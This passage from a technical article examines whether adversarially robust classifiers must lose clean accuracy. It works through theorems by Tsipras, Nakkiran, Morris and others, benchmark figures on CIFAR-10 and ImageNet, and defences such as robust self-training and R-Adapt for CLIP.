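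Noise in the outcomes lowers the threshold in Ribeiro and colleagues' theorem because it increases ‖y‖₁ without strengthening the relationship between features and outcomes. If half the variance in the outcomes is noise, the threshold for normally distributed features falls from about 1.25 to about 0.89.

### Choosing the radius

Adversarial training returns the perfect fit at one radius and the zero model at a slightly larger one, so an analyst who reports that zero is the most robust model has to justify the radius. The most direct way is to know how large the perturbations can be. If x comes from a thermometer that can be wrong by at most 0.2 degrees, a radius of 0.2 is reasonable and 5/3 is too large.

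Ribeiro and colleagues offer a different justification, which doesn't involve attackers. Suppose the outcomes are a linear function of the features plus noise, and each feature can change by up to δ. They prove an upper limit on the error of the model's predictions, provided that the radius is larger than

$$\frac{3\,\lVert X^\top \varepsilon \rVert_\infty}{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert_1},$$

where ε contains the noise in each outcome and ‖·‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest absolute entry. Doubling the noise doubles both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the analyst doesn't need to know how noisy the outcomes are. For normally distributed noise, a radius proportional to √(log p / n) is large enough with high probability, where p is the number of features and n the number of examples. With 100 times as much data, the radius can be a tenth as large.

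The true noise is unknown, but random numbers can be used in its place to choose the radius. In a test on predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes, a radius chosen this way worked about as well as a lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on data held out from training.

This formula has the same form as the threshold for the zero model, with noise in place of the outcomes. If the features have no effect, the outcomes are pure noise and the recommended radius is more than three times the threshold, so training correctly returns the zero model.

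In simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training radius with the lowest error under attack was not always the radius of the attack, so even an analyst who knows the size of the attacks may do better by training with a different radius.

### What a single worst-case figure hides

The constant and the fragile classifier in the earlier table both have a robust accuracy of 10%. Without an adversary, the fragile classifier is right nine times as often as the constant. It is never less accurate, yet the worst-case score ranks the two equally. Reporting clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy solves this problem, but it means accepting that one number is not enough.

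Judged by its worst case, a rule that always gives the same answer can score better than one that makes good use of data. Course notes from the University of Washington describe a student whose class starts in 7 minutes. Walking takes 9 minutes, so a student who walks is always 2 minutes late. The bus takes 3, 6, 9 or 12 minutes, depending on traffic. The student can glance at the street first, but how busy it looks is an unreliable sign of traffic. The street looks busy 20% of the time when there is no traffic, 40% when traffic is light, 60% when it is regular and 80% when it is heavy.

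| Expected minutes late | No traffic | Light | Regular | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always take the bus | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Walk only if the street looks busy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.45 |

Always walking has the best worst case, at 2 minutes. It is a constant rule because it ignores the street. If the four levels of traffic are equally common, looking first is better by about half a minute on average. If only the other three levels are equally common, always walking has the lower average only when traffic is heavy on more than 61% of mornings.

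The same conflict affects good estimators in a milder form. For 100 votes, multiplying the sample mean by 10/11 gives the estimator with the lowest worst-case risk. Its risk is about 0.0083 whatever the true mean is. If all true means between -1 and 1 are equally likely, the ordinary sample mean has an average risk of 0.0067. With 20 or more votes, the sample mean always has a lower average risk than the estimator with the lowest worst-case risk.

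An average requires a prior, a judgment of how likely each situation is. Balakrishnan (2016), in *Lecture 11*, lists not depending on an arbitrary prior as an advantage of worst-case risk. But worst-case risk does depend on which situations we allow, and this choice can matter just as much. If we exclude heavy traffic, the bus never makes the student later than walking would, and always walking is not even admissible.

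## The case that robust classifiers must lose accuracy

Zhang and colleagues' striped example shows that the most accurate classifier can be the least robust, but it relies on perturbations that change the correct class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) made a stronger case a year earlier. In its example, a good robust classifier exists but can't be as accurate as the best ordinary one, however much data we have.

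### One strong feature and many weak ones

There are two equally common classes, +1 and -1. The strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 and -η for class -1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations short of its mean, so it is right 99.87% of the time.

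Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. The strong feature can drop from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't affect its sign. But shifting each weak feature by 0.06 moves their average from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. Averaging reduces random errors because they partly cancel, but the adversary's shifts don't cancel because they all go in the same direction.

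| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | at most 0.6% |
| Constant | 50% | 50% |

The Bayes classifier uses all the features and weights them optimally for clean data. This makes it the most accurate of the four, but when the features conflict, its prediction nearly always matches the weak ones, so the adversary can almost always fool it.

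### Why no classifier can have both

In clean data, the weak features come from the distribution for the correct class, so they conflict with the strong feature only when it is wrong, which is 5% of the time. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so they now conflict with the strong feature only when it is right, which is 95% of the time.

A classifier sees only the features, so it has to treat both kinds of conflict alike. Suppose it is always right on clean inputs where the features agree, and sides with the strong feature in a share q of the conflicts. Then

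$$\text{clean accuracy} = 1 - 0.05\,q, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le 0.95\,q.$$

Moving q from 1 to 0 gains 5 points of clean accuracy and costs 95 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general version. If the strong feature is right with probability p (at least one half) and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

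With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%. The limit falls to 19% at 99% clean accuracy and to 1.9% at 99.9%.

More data cannot help, because an attacked input can look just like a clean input from the other class. For example, an attacked input might have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class -1. On clean data, the odds that such an input belongs to class -1 are more than three million to one, so the accurate classifier answers -1. The pollster had the same problem, because 50 votes on each side could have come from an honest sample or a tampered one.

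The bound requires only a small loss of clean accuracy. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone gives up about 5 points and gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy. The size of the loss depends on how well the features that the adversary can't reverse predict the label. If the strong feature were right 99% of the time, the loss would be less than a point, and if it were right 75% of the time, it would be about 25 points. If it were no better than a coin toss, the fraction in the bound would be 1, and no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 50%. A constant classifier reaches 50%, so in this extreme case a useless model has the highest possible robust accuracy.

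### Which classifiers the theorem covers

Later papers describe the scope of this result differently. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes it as a result about a task for which no good robust classifier exists, and contrasts that task with others where only simple classifiers, such as linear ones, have to be fragile.

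Nakkiran is right that the theorem covers any classifier. Its proof uses only the probabilities with which the classifier answers +1 in each situation, so it applies to a neural network of any size and even to a rule that answers partly at random. The confusion may come from another theorem in the same paper, which is about support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier. When the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives such a classifier more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes it rely only on the strong feature. Nakkiran's wording is a little too strong, though. The theorem rules out a classifier that exceeds 99% on both clean and robust accuracy, but most people would call one with 95% robust accuracy good.

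The theorem applies only to one invented task and only to perturbations with a radius of at least 2η. With smaller perturbations the conflict can disappear. At a radius of 0.01, the average of the 10,000 weak features still has a robust accuracy of 97.7%, so it beats the strong feature on both standard and robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy falls to 84% at a radius of 0.02 and to 50% at 0.03.

### Regression and steep predictors

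The same conflict appears when a model predicts a number. A small perturbation changes the prediction by roughly the size of the perturbation times the steepness of the predictor at that point. If some predictor with nearly the lowest possible clean error is also fairly flat, a model can be robust with little loss of accuracy. Otherwise, a robust predictor has to be less accurate.

Linear regression is the easiest case to calculate, because a linear predictor is equally steep everywhere. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study the same setting as Xing and colleagues, but add noise with variance σ² to the outcomes. For true parameters θ₀, a model with parameters θ and a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε,

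$$\text{clean error} = E = \sigma^2 + \lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2,$$

$$\text{worst-case error} = E + \varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt{E}.$$

As before, the adversary adds ε‖θ‖ to the absolute value of each prediction error before it is squared. The parameters that best balance accuracy and robustness are scaled-down versions of the true parameters.

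The table shows the case where the true parameters have length 1, the noise variance is 1 and the radius is 0.5.

| Share of the true parameters kept | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% (zero model) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under attack, the zero model does slightly better here than the true parameters. Keeping about half of the true parameters gives the lowest worst-case error but raises the clean error by 23%. Keeping 80% is probably better, since it gives about two thirds of the possible improvement and raises the clean error by only 4%. Xing and colleagues showed that without noise, the true parameters would have been the best choice at this radius, so robustness would not have raised the clean error.

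*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) generalizes this to other kinds of features and perturbations. It works out how much clean error we have to accept to get within a constant factor of the lowest possible worst-case error, and calls this the free lunch threshold. For the features in the table, the threshold corresponds to shrinking the true parameters by a share r²/(1 + r²), where r is the radius. A radius of 0.5 gives a shrinkage of 20%, which is the 80% row. When the perturbations are small, the added clean error is very small. For a radius of 0.1, the shrinkage is only 1%, and the added clean error is about a hundredth of a percent of the variance that the features explain.

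It can be much larger if the adversary can change many features at once. Suppose the outcome is the sum of 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no noise, so the outcome has a standard deviation of 10. If the adversary can move every feature by 0.2, it can move the sum by 20, which gives the true model a worst-case squared error of 400, compared with 100 for the zero model. Any linear model that removes at least three quarters of the zero model's clean error must have weights that sum to at least half of the true model's total, so the adversary can move its prediction by at least 10. Under attack, every such model is worse than always predicting zero. This happens because random variation grows with the square root of the number of features, while the adversary's influence grows in proportion to the number. The weak features in the classification example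 were so fragile for the same reason.

Javanmard and colleagues' limit holds only for algorithms that return a linear model, although they describe it as one that no algorithm can beat, even with unlimited data and computing power. In the earlier example with four data points, a nonlinear rule did better under attack than every straight line through the origin.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified version of the networks behind language models, which learns to classify from examples in its input. In all but the simplest form of the task, adversarial training leaves the model with a higher clean error than the Bayes classifier, even with unlimited data.

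### Do real images behave like the example?

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in images of handwritten fives and sevens. With ordinary training, a linear classifier used even pixels only weakly correlated with the digit. After adversarial training, it ignored every pixel whose correlation was below a threshold set by the adversary's strength. Giving the classifier only the most strongly correlated pixels also made it robust, without adversarial training. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the theory predicts.

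They then trained deep networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1.

| Radius | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
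| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.2%, so the drop grew from under 3 points to almost 13 as the radius increased. Training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images recovered some of the lost accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only once there were enough examples to train a good ordinary classifier, so a shortage of training data is not a good explanation for the loss. With fewer examples, it sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. Javanmard and colleagues found the same reversal in linear regression, where adversarial training lowered the clean error when the model had more parameters than examples and raised it when there were plenty of examples.

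Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy, though. On the full set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy was 99.4% after adversarial training with a small perturbation radius of 0.1 and 99.3% after ordinary training.

### The loss in published models

These networks date from 2018, and robust classifiers have improved a good deal since. Papers about them usually report clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for 186 robust image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks.

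Bunzel compared each model's clean accuracy with that of several ordinary models. The most informative comparison is with an ordinary model of the same architecture, because it comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. If no figure had been published for that architecture, Bunzel used a related architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

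| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
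| ImageNet, each pixel up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The average loss against matched architectures is thus between 3.5 and 17.5 points. On the first CIFAR-10 test, the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of the same images correctly, so the robust model makes more than ten times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking.

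Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models to an ordinary model, but 94 of these matches use a related architecture instead of the same one. The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 is probably too high for this reason. The most robust model on that test has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a stated loss of 20.21 points, so the matched ordinary model must score 95.34%. Bunzel gives exactly that figure for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

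Other differences could make the loss look too small. About a quarter of the robust models on the first CIFAR-10 test and on CIFAR-100 used extra training data, which the matched ordinary models often lacked. On ImageNet, where every match is exact, one robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points. But Bunzel took the ordinary ImageNet figures from the original training recipes, and an ordinary model trained with the improved recipes that came later would probably have won.

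A more basic limit is that the benchmark only measures models people have built, which can't show how much accuracy the best possible robust model would lose. The newest of these models dates from 2024, and the trend up to then suggests that a good part of the early loss was avoidable. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2020 had an average clean accuracy of 60.3%, about 30 points below the best ordinary model of the time. For those published in 2024, the average was 77.4% and the gap was less than 14 points. These figures don't show whether the gap will eventually close.

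### People and very large models

People seem to show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since we recognize photographs accurately and tiny changes to the pixels rarely fool us. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models already outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. On this view, people resemble the classifier that relies on the strong feature alone, and give up a little accuracy for robustness. This conjecture is reasonable, but the example doesn't prove it.

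Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how robust people are on CIFAR-10. They first trained networks of different sizes on up to 300 million artificial images, and their best model reached 74% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. From the trend across models, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% however large the models and data sets became. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level by scaling alone would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that time's leading chips.

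They then showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best model. From the answers, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because about one perturbed image in ten no longer matched its original label. One picture labelled "horse" had changed so much that people disagreed with the label. The human study was small, so the two figures may be so close partly by luck.

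This is good evidence that perfect robust accuracy is impossible at that radius. It is weaker evidence that robustness must reduce clean accuracy, because a classifier could still be right on every unperturbed image and on 90% of the perturbed ones. As in the striped example, the classifier fails on the other 10% because the perturbations change the correct class. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the test needs to be fixed so that attacks produce only images that still fit their labels.

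## The case that the loss can be avoided

Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness reduces accuracy on one invented task, and nobody disputes the proof. However, the theorem holds only for some distributions of data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes clear in restating it, and the distribution of photographs may not be one of them. Researchers who think the measured loss is avoidable have attributed it to classifiers that are too simple, a shortage of data, the definition of robust error, or the training method. Most of their arguments explain the loss on photographs without contradicting the theorem.

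### Classifiers that are too simple

In 2019, Nakkiran gave an example in which simple classifiers cannot be both robust and accurate, but more complex ones can. Every feature is 1 or -1 and matches the correct class, also 1 or -1, 51% of the time. With 10,000 features, their sum averages 200 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 100, so it has the right sign about 97.7% of the time. An adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can move the sum by 5,000, which is nearly always enough to reverse its sign. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 29.

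Rounding each feature back to 1 or -1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely, so a classifier that rounds is right 97.7% of the time with or without an adversary. A linear classifier can't round. For linear classifiers that add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1,$$

where γ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of features. As the clean error approaches 0, the robust error has to approach 1. A linear classifier that uses a single feature scores 51% on both clean and robust accuracy, barely better than a constant.

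Rounding works here only because each feature has two possible values. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the correct class is the result of a very long calculation on the features, and one extra feature contains the answer in a signal weak enough for an adversary to erase. An ordinary classifier can read the extra feature, but a robust one has to do the calculation, which can take exponentially longer. Nakkiran admits that such a task is unlikely to occur in nature.

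Neither example counters the argument of Tsipras and colleagues, because their theorem covers classifiers of any complexity. Nakkiran replies that classifying photographs can't be like the task in their theorem, because people classify photographs robustly.

Morris and colleagues later studied the case where the classifier can be arbitrarily complex. With two classes, a classifier divides the space of inputs into two regions. They showed that the distance between the boundary of the Bayes classifier and that of the classifier with the lowest robust error at radius ε is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. An earlier bound by two of them weakened quickly as the number of features grew. With ten features, dividing the radius by 100 lowered that bound by only a third, whereas it divides the √ε bound by 10 and the ε bound by 100.

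Suppose red dots on a map are more common west of a border and blue dots more common east of it, and the difference grows steadily with distance from the border. Suppose also that the robust classifier's red region bulges a distance D into the east. Labelling a disc inside the bulge blue would correct more dots than it mislabels, by a margin proportional to D. But an adversary can push nearby dots across the disc's edge, which adds errors. Relative to the disc's area, these errors are proportional to ε divided by the disc's radius.

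The disc must stay east of the border. If the border is jagged, a disc at the tip of the bulge can have a radius of only about D/2, so the penalty for the cut is proportional to ε/D. The cut therefore lowers robust error whenever D is larger than some multiple of ε/D, which means larger than some multiple of √ε. No bulge can be that large, because the robust classifier already has the lowest robust error. Along a smooth border, a disc of fixed size fits however small the bulge is. The penalty is then proportional to ε, and so is the size of the largest possible bulge.

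A small shift of the boundary also costs little clean accuracy, because the two classes are almost equally common near the Bayes boundary.

The assumptions are demanding, because there must be some data everywhere, with no empty gap between the classes. The constants also grow with the number of features, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for a photograph with thousands of pixel values. With a finite training set, both classes must occur everywhere in the region, and the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of features d. Morris and colleagues put this number at no more than about ε<sup>-3d</sup>, or closer to ε<sup>-2d</sup> for a smooth boundary. At a radius ε of 0.1, the smooth case requires roughly 10,000 examples for two features and 10<sup>20</sup> for ten.

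Tsipras and colleagues' task doesn't meet these assumptions, since its strong feature has only two possible values. The two theorems are therefore compatible.

### The distance between classes

A model can be robust without losing accuracy if the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four sets of images. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

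| Images | Usual radius | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An adversary can turn two images into the same image only if the distance between them is at most twice the radius. Every distance in the table is larger than that. House numbers come closest to this limit, with a distance of 0.094 where twice the radius is 0.062. Yang and colleagues got that distance after removing three images, out of 73,257 in the training set, that were very noisy or had conflicting labels.

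It follows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, such as one that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. Suppose all CIFAR-10 images, including those nobody has taken yet, are as well separated as the training set. Each image is then at least 0.212 from any other class. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

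To build this classifier, we would need every image that could occur in each class, but a training set is only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to some dog in the training set than to any cat. The separation figures can't rule this out, because they measure only the distance to the wrong class. Separation on this measure is also easy to achieve, since two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much.

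Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, but argue that closer pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test set. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), however, argues that robust accuracy has a ceiling, because a classifier can't be right on every example in a neighbourhood where the correct class is uncertain.

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, both classes can produce the same input, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value. Yang and colleagues argue that photographs differ from the task because there is a gap between their classes. Morris and colleagues' theorem assumes there is no such gap, so the theorem and Yang and colleagues' argument can't both apply to the same data.

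Training finds networks that are robust on their training images. This is possible in principle whenever the radius is less than half the distance between classes, and *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters a network needs to do it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on new ones. Clean accuracy also fell, from 99.8% on the training images to 83.5% on new ones.

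Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On images of house numbers, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%, so the robust method was still 2.6 points less accurate.

### Too little data

Adversarial training in effect adds perturbed copies of the training examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how, in linear regression, such copies can make a model less accurate even though their labels are correct.

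Suppose an outcome is the sum of the first and third of three features, so the true parameters are (1, 0, 1). The only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and outcome 1. Many parameters fit it, and a common rule picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a perturbed copy with features (1, 1, 0), whose outcome is also 1, changes the smallest fitting parameters to (0.5, 0.5, 1), which give weight to the irrelevant second feature. If the features are independent with mean 0, and the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the model's error rises from 1 to 2.5.

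| Training | Parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| With the perturbed copy | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| With the perturbed copy and unlabelled inputs | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |

The last row uses robust self-training. This method trains an ordinary model, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on the original and newly labelled data together. The second feature varies a lot in the unlabelled inputs, so putting weight on it changes the predictions a lot. Among the parameters that fit both examples, the method picks those whose predictions stay closest to the ordinary model's.

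Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error is no higher than its clean error. Robust self-training picks the model nearest to the ordinary one that fits both the original and the perturbed examples. The true parameters also fit these examples, so the model it picks can't be further from the true parameters than the ordinary model is.

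The proof assumes that perturbations never change the correct outcome and that one linear model is right on every input, perturbed or not. Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such model, so the proof too explains the measured loss but not their theorem. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper on fitting a curve to a staircase, self-training removed most of the loss.

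It also helped on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and a pixel radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the unlabelled images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. When the perturbations were rotations and small shifts of the image, adversarial training alone raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

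Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labelled training set grows, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had found that the loss appears only once there is enough data. Both can be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min and others in which, for small perturbations, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then disappears.

However, the amount of data needed may be enormous. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. Each input has a set of large features, each 1 or -1, and a random table gives the correct class for every combination of them. A further, tiny feature also gives the class. An ordinary classifier can use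 the tiny feature and always be right, but an adversary can set it to 0, so a robust classifier has to learn the table.

With 22 large features, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, reveals at most 1.2% of them, and any method can only guess the rest. The method's robust accuracy therefore averages at most 50.6%, while a constant classifier averages 50%. More data would help here, whereas even unlimited data doesn't help in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

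Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this in photographs. They used networks with provable robustness and measured the share of new images that were provably classified correctly under every perturbation up to a Euclidean length of 36/255. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training data raised this share by about 5 percentage points. The networks could fit the training images robustly, so their design was not the obstacle. One network reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% proven robust accuracy, depending only on the training objective. At 5 points per doubling, going from 62% to 90% would take about 50 times as much data, and probably more, because the gains shrink near the top.

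Their other experiments partly support the opposing view. They removed the 512 patterns along which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of the images correctly from what remained. So photographs contain features that are useful but too faint for a robust classifier to rely on, much like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task. It is still uncertain whether a robust classifier with enough data could do as well without them.

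### A different definition of robust error

Adversarial training usually pushes a model to give the same class probabilities at every point within the radius of a training input. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this requirement is too strict and creates part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one image and 0.7 for a slightly different one. A model that gives exactly these probabilities is as accurate as possible, but the usual robust error penalizes it for not giving 0.9 both times. Pang and colleagues would compare the model with the truth at the perturbed input instead. With p for the true probabilities, q for the model's and D for a measure of the distance between them, the two definitions are

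$$\text{usual: } E\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x),\, q(x')\big)\Big], \qquad \text{proposed: } E\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x'),\, q(x')\big)\Big],$$

where x' is any input within the radius of x. The proposed error is zero when the model gives the true probabilities everywhere. Pang and colleagues call this local equivariance, because the output should change when the truth does.

They prove that the two errors differ by at most C, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Reducing the usual error therefore helps at first, but once it falls below C, the model's predictions vary less within the radius than the true probabilities do. In a simulation where C was about 0.12, the proposed error began to rise when the usual error had fallen to roughly 0.12.

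Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues can't minimize the proposed error directly. Their analysis led them to train with squared error instead of the usual loss function. On CIFAR-10, with a million artificial images, this raised clean accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% and left robust accuracy at about 61%. Much of the gain seems to come from a lower weight on robustness, because doubling that weight brought clean accuracy back down to 86.6%. They accept that some loss of accuracy can remain when data is limited.

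The new definition works well for Zhang and colleagues' striped example, where the perturbations change the correct class and the Bayes classifier correctly changes its prediction. It is less convincing for Tsipras and colleagues' task. On clean data, an input that looks like an attacked one would almost certainly belong to the other class, so the proposed error would count the Bayes classifier as robust. But the attack didn't change the input's class, and the classifier still misclassifies it.

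### Changing only the first layers

The training method can also reduce accuracy unnecessarily. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. Earlier defences retrain the whole network on perturbed images. Nie and colleagues found that most of the resulting robustness comes from the first few layers, while the changes to later layers mainly reduce accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. In one test, copying only the first layer of a robust CLIP into the ordinary one raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55%. Copying the next component, the first attention layer, raised it to about 81%.

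Their own method, R-Adapt, leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged. It blurs the image slightly and mixes a fixed set of numbers into the output of the first attention layer. In most versions, the fixed numbers replace that output entirely, which turns the layer into a constant model. The network still works because a bypass carries the image around the layer.

The table gives averages over 16 sets of images at a pixel radius of 4/255. TeCoA, TGA and FARE are earlier defences. PGD is a standard attack that improves a perturbation step by step. AutoAttack is a collection of attacks that researchers usually consider stronger than PGD.

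| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| TGA | 56.3% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 48.4% | 39.2% |
| R-Adapt, trained on 2,000 images | 67.0% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

All the versions of R-Adapt have a clean accuracy between 64% and 67%, compared with 49% to 56% for the earlier defences. The best version scores 2.8 points below unprotected CLIP, while the earlier defences score 13 to 20 points below it.

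The improvement in robustness is less certain. A robust classifier has to withstand every allowed perturbation, so the lower of the two attack figures is the better estimate. By that estimate, the best version of R-Adapt scores 53.5% and FARE 52.8%, nearly a tie, and the version without training falls well behind. A stronger attack could lower any of these figures. The gain in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of attack. It is good evidence that earlier methods gave up far more accuracy than their level of robustness required, though it has no bearing on Tsipras and colleagues' theorem.

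Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can also reduce the loss. In Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 comparison, the robust model with the highest clean accuracy is such a combination. It scores 4.3 points below the best ordinary model, while the robust models average 12 points below it.

R-Adapt loses little accuracy on average, but it loses more on some datasets. The best version's clean accuracy drops from 90.8% to 81.5% on photographs of food and from 54.8% to 45.6% on satellite images. On PCAM, a test with two equally common classes of tissue image, it scores 52.4% without an attack and 49.6% under AutoAttack, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

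## Scores and training goals that a constant model can satisfy

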